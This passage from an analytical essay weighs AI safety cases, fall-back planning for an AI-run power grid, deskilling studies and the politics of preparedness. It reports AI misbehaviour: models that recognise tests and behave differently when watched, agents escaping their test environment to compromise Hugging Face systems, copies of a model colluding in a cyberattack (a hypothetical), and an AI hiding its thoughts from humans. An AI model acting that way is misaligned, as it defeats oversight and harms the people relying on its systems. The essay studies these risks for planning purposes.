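P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000095 + 0.0005 = 0.0005095

or about 1 in 1,960. That is 51 times the developer's figure, and 98 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. The developer could lower the first number from 1 in 100,000 to zero and the total would still be 1 in 2,000. In a legal article about particle colliders, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10 to the power of minus 40. No argument is reliable enough to support a number like that.

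The 5 per cent is an informed guess. Ord and his co-authors divide an argument into its theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. If the theory behind the safety case is 99 per cent likely to be adequate, the model 97 per cent and the calculations 99 per cent, the whole argument has about a 95 per cent chance of being sound. They cite evidence that errors are common even where people try hard to avoid them: a dose error rate of 1 to 2 per cent in hospital drug charts, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed. Most of those flaws came from rounding or transcription, and few would overturn a safety case. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals.

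Even after the correction, a planner who goes by expected value would still deploy, because at 1 in 1,960 the expected harm is about 102 million euros a year, a quarter of the saving. The total exceeds the break-even probability of 1 in 500 only if the chance of a flaw is above about 20 per cent, or if the risk under a flawed case is above about 1 in 25. An estimate of the risk under a flawed case is harder to defend than one of the chance of a flaw, because it applies when the analysts have misunderstood their own system.

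Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error could make an estimate too high just as easily as too low. But when an estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room for the truth to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher, so allowing for error raises the estimate. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers an estimate that is close to certainty.

A second, independent safety case helps far more than refining the first. If each case has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400. If the risk stays at 1 in 100,000 as long as at least one case is sound, the total risk falls to about 1 in 28,600. Most of that gain disappears if both cases rely on the same tests of the same model, because they are then not independent.

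### How long a clean record has to be

The planners could try to rely on experience instead of arguments. If the yearly probability of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95 per cent confidence, they need a failure-free record long enough that it would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring at that *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* as approximately 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

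The country would need about 1,500 failure-free years to show that the yearly risk is below the break-even probability of 1 in 500, and 300,000 to confirm the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000. Nobody disputed that the yearly risk is below about 10 per cent, which is all that thirty failure-free years would show.

Data from other countries could help. Fifty grids running the same controller for thirty years would supply 1,500 grid-years of data, if the grids were similar and failed independently. But it is doubtful that they would fail independently when they all use the same model, and a major update to that model arguably restarts the count of grid-years. Simulation can supply millions of grid-years overnight, but only covers the kinds of failure that the programmers put into the simulator.

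Under deep uncertainty, then, a clean record cannot show that the risk is below the ceiling in premise 2 within any period that a government plans for. Some of the evidence has to come from understanding how the system works, so the risk estimate must again be corrected for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

### Predicted and observed accident rates

Nuclear power is a rare case in which a calculated risk can be compared with a long record. The American reactor safety study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one melt. There have been five, not counting smaller partial melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

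If the calculation's prediction of one core melt were right, five or more independent melts would happen by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as a single event reduces the total to three, and three or more events would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, which is only suggestive evidence that the estimate was too low. The study also concerned American designs, and Chernobyl's was Soviet. The estimate may have been several times too low for the world's reactors as a whole. The stated margin of error was more clearly wrong. In 1978, official reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty.

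The Space Shuttle managers did much worse. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68, with a 95 per cent range of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 are both within that range. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight, so it didn't support the managers' figure over the engineers', but NASA treated it as if it did. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) describes how engineers had documented erosion in the booster seals for years, while each safe return made the next approval easier. By the eve of the launch, the burden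 of proof had shifted to the people urging caution, who had to prove the flight unsafe.

### Why tests of AI leave so much doubt

Barkett and colleagues see the same false assurance in AI development, where companies take a model's good test results and uneventful release as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Test results also carry ordinary statistical uncertainty. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the simulated network attack described earlier, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 3 to 56 per cent. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, for an interval of 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps widely with GPT-5.5's.

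A large sample is less reassuring when the system acts very often. If a controller passes 10,000 trials without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate below 3 in 10,000. If it then issues 100,000 commands a day, it could still make almost 30 errors a day.

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. A model that recognises a test could behave well during the test and differently in use, and more trials would then only measure its behaviour under test more precisely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that the company's models may notice tests more than the company believes. It adds that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

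Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to describe how likely the steps of its argument are. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to detect. If such misalignment exists, it considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Using words is more honest than inventing numbers, but a reader cannot put "very unlikely" into the flawed-argument formula, and the phrase could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000.

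Tests can also become too easy, as Cybench did. Once a model solves everything in a test, the result shows only a minimum level of ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests of automated research, which left Anthropic less sure of its "low" rating for that danger. The evaluation group METR reported the same trend in November, describing the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

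Two security failures that came to light in 2026 show how much can go unnoticed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped their test environment and compromised live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Barkett and colleagues recount from OpenAI's report. The grid planners had assumed that a dangerous controller in a simulator could not bring down the grid. That is true only if the simulator is isolated from all other systems, and OpenAI's experience gives them a reason to check this before they run the test. Anthropic disclosed the other failure, an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter relevant to chemical and biological risks. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and downgraded its past assessment as a result. During that time, an analyst who relied on the filter would have been using a flawed safety case.

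### METR's review of Anthropic's figures

A developer's own account of the evidence adds to the doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published in August 2026 with what it kept confidential. Publicly, the company described AI's speed-up of its research as large but less than a doubling. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

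The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

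Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's own estimate, made with staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its methods of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The second range is more useful, because a confidence interval accounts for chance in the data but not for the analyst's choices. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

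The public cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up rival developers. METR also disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

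The speed of recent research is much easier to estimate than the chance of an unprecedented disaster, because the research has already happened and the company has the records. If informed people with those records can still reach estimates anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, a safety case that gives the probability of catastrophe to within a factor of three deserves suspicion.

### Whether the disputes will be settled in time

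Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though he does not claim that the figure is precise (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He uses it to express his view that several fundamental debates about AI remain open and that nobody should expect to settle them before it is too late to change course. He therefore thinks people must act while still uncertain instead of waiting for agreement, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

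According to the summary of Irving's account in *Media Monitor* (2026), an AI system could kill everyone using four skills, all close to what companies already train for: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning with other agents. In an interview with Tom Reed, recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving also expected a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence, and the episode summary calls it alarming that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. If he is right about the shift, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence of how their successors will behave, and observation could not settle the question until the danger had already arrived.

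Science is slow to settle disputes even when nothing is hidden. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that scientific norms exclude evidence that would persuade a careful individual, so science reaches the truth later than such a person could. It mentions Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. The UN's climate panel did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995.

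Sceptics argue that AI will leave time to learn. Pinker, who has doubted AI doom scenarios since 2018, treats AI safety as a separate issue. LeCun gives a fuller argument in the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures at each stage. People's own AI assistants would filter out manipulation much as spam filters block junk email, and new techniques would spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. On this view, each small failure provides evidence, and disagreement about the risk narrows as the technology develops.

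A sceptic can also challenge the 50 per cent itself. If one assigns a 50 per cent chance to any open question, the answer depends on how one divides the question. If extinction required three independent things to go wrong, and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 8. Irving's figure expresses how unsure he is, but it is not a measurement of the risk.

Sceptics also have to justify their estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 because they expect development to be gradual and failures to be recoverable, but allows a 5 per cent chance that this reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10. The total risk is then about 1 in 200. To get a much lower figure, the sceptic needs to be nearly certain of both assumptions or have a second argument that depends on neither.

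The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Expert opinion on how much AI speeds up AI research moved within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's estimate of about two surprised many people. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of what it expected from future models. Evidence can therefore resolve some disputes about AI quickly. But this dispute concerned work already under way, for which a company had measurements. Nobody has comparable records of whether people can control a system more capable than themselves, because no such system has yet been built.

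## What a working fall-back is and what it costs

Premise 3 of the argument for refusal is that no viable fall-back exists and nobody will fund one. To test this premise, the grid planners have to find out how quickly a fall-back could take over, how well it would work and what it would cost to keep ready.

### Kinds of fall-back

The takeover times below are rough guesses for an operator that has prepared well. Only drills can give the real ones.

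| Fall-back | Takeover time | Loss of performance | Faults it may share with the failed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or simpler AI model | Seconds to minutes, if already loaded | Small at first, growing as the main model improves | Training data, security holes, the provider's servers |
| Conventional software | Seconds to minutes, if already running | Moderate, and worse in unusual conditions | Sensors and networks |
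| Manual operation | Minutes to hours, or weeks if staff have left | Slower and less efficient | Sensors, displays and communications |
| Reduced service | Minutes to hours | Some users go without | Whatever system does the rationing |
| Doing without | None | Total | None |

On a power grid, the fall-backs would be last year's controller, the fixed-rule software that engineers used before AI, human operators in control rooms, rotating power cuts, and candles.

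The best fall-back depends on what has failed. An older model from the same provider is a good replacement for a new model that has started to misbehave, but a poor one when the provider's servers are down. On 3 September 2026 Anthropic confirmed errors on three of its models at once, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

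Aaron Scher has proposed that regulators require AI providers to keep weaker, more trustworthy models tested and ready, much as hospitals must keep backup power. Suppose a provider learns that copies of its newest model are colluding in a cyberattack, and many customers rely on that model for cyberdefence. The provider would immediately send those customers' requests to the previous model, using instructions it had already adapted and tested. The customers would put human security specialists on call until the provider had found and fixed the fault.

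Scher wants providers to pay for this in advance. They have too little reason to make shutting down easy, because they keep the profits from normal operation while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. He leaves two problems unsolved. The weaker model may have the same security holes as the stronger one, and if several generations of models turn out to be untrustworthy, the last trusted one may be too weak to do the work. The second problem is more serious because it grows as customers build services that only the newest models can run.

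### Fall-backs that exist only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts a firm's uses of AI by how the firm could carry on without them. A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the firm could return to a reduced or non-AI service in time, and "irreducible" if the firm has no viable fall-back. Shelby writes mainly for British financial firms, whose regulators already require them to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service.

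Shelby's central claim is that a fall-back that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight, which firms often name as their protection against AI failure, protects them only if the people who would take over are on the staff, can still do the job without AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability.

A bank that replaces its fixed-rule program for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model has a fall-back if it maintains the old program. If it scraps the program and has no other way to check payments, the new model is irreducible, even if the bank's risk register lists it as replaceable. A firm with an AI customer-service assistant is safe for as long as its human contact centre could handle the calls, but the longer the assistant works well, the more reason managers have to shrink the centre.

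A fall-back also needs a trigger, because an AI system can fail without stopping. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps returning scores promptly for a new kind of customer while the scores get worse. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running would not detect this. The firm therefore has to test the model regularly on cases with known answers, and decide in advance how many errors it will accept before switching to the fall-back. Somebody on shift must also have the authority to switch without waiting for permission.

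Shelby's framework is qualitative, relies on three invented examples and gives no prices.

### How to cost a fall-back

1. List every function that depends on the AI system.
2. Set the longest tolerable outage for each function.
3. Choose a fall-back that can take over within that time, and price the spare capacity, staff, training, drills and duplicate suppliers it needs.
4. Add the lasting cost of keeping skills in use, which is the saving that the operator gives up whenever people do work that the AI could do.

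The first step is harder than it looks. Shelby notes that AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or that a team wires it into a workflow without recording it. For the grid, the first three steps might produce this list:

| Function | Longest tolerable outage | Fall-back |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing supply and demand | Seconds | Conventional automatic control |
| Rerouting power around a fault | Minutes | Operators on shift |
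| Scheduling power stations | Hours | Human planners |
| Forecasting demand | A day | A simpler model |
| Planning maintenance | Weeks | Doing without |

The cost of a fall-back depends largely on how long an outage can be tolerated. Nobody can take over the balancing of a national grid within seconds, so the fall-back for the first function has to be software that is already running. The fall-back for the last function requires no spending.

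Suppose that the whole fall-back comes to 150 million euros a year.

| Item | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| 600 operators and engineers at 120,000 euros each | 72 |
| Control rooms, separate communications and conventional software | 40 |
| Training and simulators | 14 |
| Second suppliers of software and restart equipment | 12 |
| Running the grid by hand for 11 days a year | 12 |
| Total | 150 |

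The last item is the cost of keeping skills in use. AI control saves about 1.1 million euros a day, which the country gives up on each day of manual operation. Almost half the budget is wages, which the country has to pay every year, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Outages and second suppliers

AI services fail often enough that the value of a duplicate supplier can be estimated from real figures. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude's programming interface was available about 99.05 per cent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, or 83 hours a year at the same rate. A firm that loses 10,000 euros an hour without AI would lose about 830,000 euros a year.

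A second supplier with the same record would almost eliminate this loss if the two failed independently. Both would be down at once for only 0.0095 × 0.0095 of the time, or about 47 minutes a year, so the firm could sensibly pay up to about 820,000 euros a year for the second contract and the work of switching. With three such suppliers, all would be down at once for about 27 seconds a year.

On 3 September 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. If the three services failed independently, that much overlap would be expected to take more than 130 years to accumulate. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. New York time, and OpenAI reported problems at 10:43. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. Tauschek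 adds in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that outside monitors recorded a shorter spell of failures at Google's Gemini, though Google posted no incident on its public status page.

One coincidence does not establish a common cause, and the other providers' availability may differ from Claude's. Still, a buyer should check what the suppliers share, such as data centres or network services. An outage at one provider could also spread to another if customers all switched to the same second provider at once and overloaded it.

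Disruption has also become more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla, which counted the days on which Americans filed more than ten times a service's median number of problem reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39. The measure probably exaggerates the trend for a fast-growing service, because more users file more reports even if reliability stays the same.

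Few outages have a published cost estimate. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts American losses from a Microsoft outage and other recent technology failures at more than $6 billion. That is about 3 per cent of the loss the grid planners expect from a single blackout, but 40 times the yearly cost of their fall-back.

### How fall-backs decay

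A fall-back can pass its first test and be useless five years later. Staff retire, and the firm hires people who have only ever worked with the AI. Programmers stop updating the old software. The AI system takes on new functions that the fall-back doesn't cover. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off an AI system does not by itself restore the human abilities the system displaced, because the organisation may by then lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in its own judgement. Staff may also keep following procedures designed around the AI. The argument is conceptual, so it gives no estimate of how quickly these abilities decline.

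The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

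The team's explanation is that doctors who get used to AI help become less attentive without it. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, halfway through the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The patients before and after may therefore have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment for age and sex missed. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have hurried, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be chance.

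In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months before. A change in patients or workload could explain both this lower rate and the fall in detection without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already lost some skill. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the Polish result.

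*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's change from before AI to after its removal was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small loss of skill, and doctors' estimates of polyp size vary.

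A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, and doctors may have improved during that time anyway.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested theirs after taking the AI away, so the doctors may have recovered any loss of skill. The Polish situation is more relevant to a fall-back, because operators who rely on AI every day would have to take over the moment it failed. Grid operators would also have less unaided practice than the Polish doctors, who still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

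### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn these concerns into a mathematical model. *H* is human skill and *D* the share of the work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. *K* is the AI's ability on the same scale. Skill changes over time as

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. It requires some existing skill, and it happens only on the work that people still do themselves. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn slowly from almost nothing. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Delegation itself changes as

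dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

so people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others delegate too (D̄ is the average). If people delegate everything, the learning term vanishes and skill decays towards zero.

The team simulated 100 workers with an AI of ability 0.9 that was unavailable 5 per cent of the time, and varied how much of the work they had to do without AI.

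| Compulsory work without AI | Skill that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise, correctly, that one AI-free day in five preserves 92 per cent more skill than no such rule. But workers would still keep only 30.5 per cent of full skill, compared with 15.9 per cent without the rule. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps them above half.

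The model also predicts that skill collapses suddenly once AI ability (*K*) passes about 0.85, and then barely recovers. The team calls the threshold a hypothesis, since no study has observed one. Both predictions follow from the assumption that learning requires existing skill. The simulation also assumes that new workers arrive with only the average skill of the current workforce, which makes recovery harder. A country with a good training college would recover better than this. The model holds *K* constant, which understates the loss of skill, because a rising *K* would encourage more delegation.

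The forgetting rates deserve particular caution because Park and colleagues fitted each one to a single result, so the data could not have contradicted the model. For medicine, they used the Polish study and treated a 21 per cent fall in detection as a 21 per cent loss of skill, which gives a rate of 0.02 a week. For airline pilots, they derived 0.002 a month from a study in which 38 per cent failed awareness tests after years of using autopilots. After one year of complete delegation, the first rate would leave 35 per cent of the original skill and the second 98 per cent. Grid planners do not know which rate would be closer to that of their own operators. They can conclude from the model that practice has to be regular, which few would dispute, but not how many days of it to fund.

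### The grid's control rooms

If control rooms stay staffed and crews are trained to restart the grid without AI, the planners expect a blackout to last 2 days instead of 20. At 10 billion euros a day, the loss falls from 200 billion to 20 billion. The fall-back costs 150 million a year, so the net saving from AI control falls from 400 million to 250 million. The break-even probability becomes 250 million divided by 20 billion, or 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 500 without the fall-back.

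Even at the planners' worst estimate, 1 in 100, the expected harm is 200 million euros a year, 50 million less than the net saving. A planner who goes by expected value would therefore deploy the controller whichever estimate is right.

This assumes that the fall-back always works. Let *q* be the share of failures in which it does, and suppose that the blackout otherwise lasts the full 20 days. At a yearly probability of 1 in 100, deployment pays if, in billions of euros,

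0.01 × (20q + 200(1 − q)) ≤ 0.25

which requires *q* to be at least 0.972. The fall-back must work in about 97 per cent of failures.

| Failures in which the fall-back works | Average loss per failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €20 billion | 1 in 80 |
| 90% | €38 billion | 1 in 152 |
| 50% | €110 billion | 1 in 440 |
| 42% | €124 billion | 1 in 498 |
| 0% | €200 billion | 1 in 800 |

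Below about 42 per cent, the country would be better off without a fall-back, because it would be paying 150 million a year for too little protection. A control room that exists only on paper may cost less, but it does nothing to reduce the loss of 200 billion.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fall-back is 97 per cent reliable, the country would need about 107 successful drills in a row. If each of the 11 days of manual operation a year counts as one drill, that would take almost ten years. The drills would also be an imperfect test, because operators know when one is coming and it does not include the cyberattack that disables the controller and the control rooms together.

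More practice would help but would use up the margin. If operators ran the grid by hand one day in five, the fall-back would cost 218 million euros a year and the break-even probability would be 1 in 110. Deployment would then lose 18 million euros a year at the worst estimate, even if the fall-back never failed. Simulators could provide some of that practice more cheaply if they reproduce the conditions of a real emergency.

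The fall-back prevents 180 billion euros of damage per failure and costs 150 million a year, so it is worth paying for if the yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 1,200. If the chance is 1 in 100, it prevents an expected loss of 1.8 billion a year. But a finance minister who believed the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000 would conclude that it costs 150 million a year to prevent an expected yearly loss of 1.8 million.

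## Whether societies pay for fall-backs

A finance minister who trusts the developer's figure has a reason not to pay for the control rooms, but one who distrusts it may also refuse. Suppose the second minister puts the yearly chance of failure at 1 in 500, which makes the fall-back worth more than twice its price. Over a four-year term the country would spend 600 million euros on it, with a 99 per cent chance that no failure would occur and the minister would have no visible benefit to show for the spending.

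Everyone connected to the grid gains from a quick restart, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each region would prefer that the others paid. Competition makes this worse, because a company bidding to run the grid can bid 150 million euros a year less if it leaves out the control rooms. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, points out that labour is one of the most visible costs on a balance sheet, so a firm that replaces staff with AI sees the saving almost at once. It may not find out what those people knew until something breaks. The paper is conceptual and has no data on this, but wages are almost half the cost of the grid's fall-back and would be an obvious place to cut.

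### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on the politics of preparedness comes from American elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county records of votes, federal disaster spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Their model of the vote for the president's party in a county was

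vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect accounts for permanent differences between counties, and the year effect for national swings. The remaining coefficients therefore reflect changes within a county that the rest of the country did not share. Damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before each election.

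In the fuller version of the model, which also included earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). If a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. The coefficient on preparedness spending was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

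Short memories do not seem to explain the difference, because voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. When Healy and Malhotra split relief by who received it, they found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Relief that went to a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, earned no votes, and a control room also benefits a whole community.

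Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million, while 1 per cent of the spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one cycle. They put the total saving per dollar at about $15 when later cycles are included, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent yearly depreciation.

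People often repeat the $15 figure without its margin of error. The standard error on the 0.105 estimate is 0.042, so the 95 per cent range for the one-cycle saving is about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Even the bottom of the range is a good return, yet the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

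### Later tests of the finding

Later studies of real elections mostly agree. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that natural disasters reduced French mayors' chances of re-election between 2008 and 2020. Voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans, even though the plans lessened the effect of disasters on municipal budgets. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on the JOP Blog, reports that incumbents who promised money for reconstruction after the German floods of 2021 gained votes.

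Surveys give nearly the opposite result. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

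The two results are compatible because survey respondents were told what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and rarely hear about a flood wall that held. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite referendums as evidence that the support is genuine. Voters approved 9 of 11 state measures on disaster preparedness (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums in general. At the general rate, about 8 of the 11 would have passed, so the result shows only that preparedness is not unusually unpopular.

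Politicians may also misjudge their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found the American public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues cite related work in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a Mexico City scheme to help households withstand water shortages did raise support for the party that ran it. The scheme was a preparedness measure, but families received it in their own homes, which fits Healy and Malhotra's finding about direct payments.

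Individuals seem to learn little from living through a disaster. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People affected by a disaster did not give more to preparedness than others did, whether their experience was measured by their own accounts or by records of disasters where they lived. Patient people gave more. In separate experiments, information about what a measure cost and how much damage it prevented changed people's support. A government that wants to fund the grid's control rooms would therefore do better to publish the 150 million and the 180 billion side by side than to wait for a blackout to change people's minds.

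### The missing backup for GPS

The United States still has no national fall-back for the Global Positioning System (GPS), eight years after a law required one. Phone networks, banks and power grids take precise time from GPS satellites, whose weak signals are easy to jam. TV Technology's *Merkhet's Sam Matheny Urges Congress to Expedite BPS Deployment* reports testimony that losing GPS would cost $1 billion a day. Matheny promotes a rival backup that uses television transmitters, but the figure matches a 2019 estimate for the US standards agency.

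The usual candidate for a GPS backup is eLoran, an improved version of a Second World War system of powerful ground-based radio transmitters. RNT Foundation's *Congress Report Suggests $200M for eLoran System* (2017) puts the price at $200 million, about what five hours without GPS would cost. The foundation campaigns for such a system, so its figure may be too low. The country already had a similar network, Loran-C, but the Coast Guard switched it off in 2010, saving about $36 million a year.

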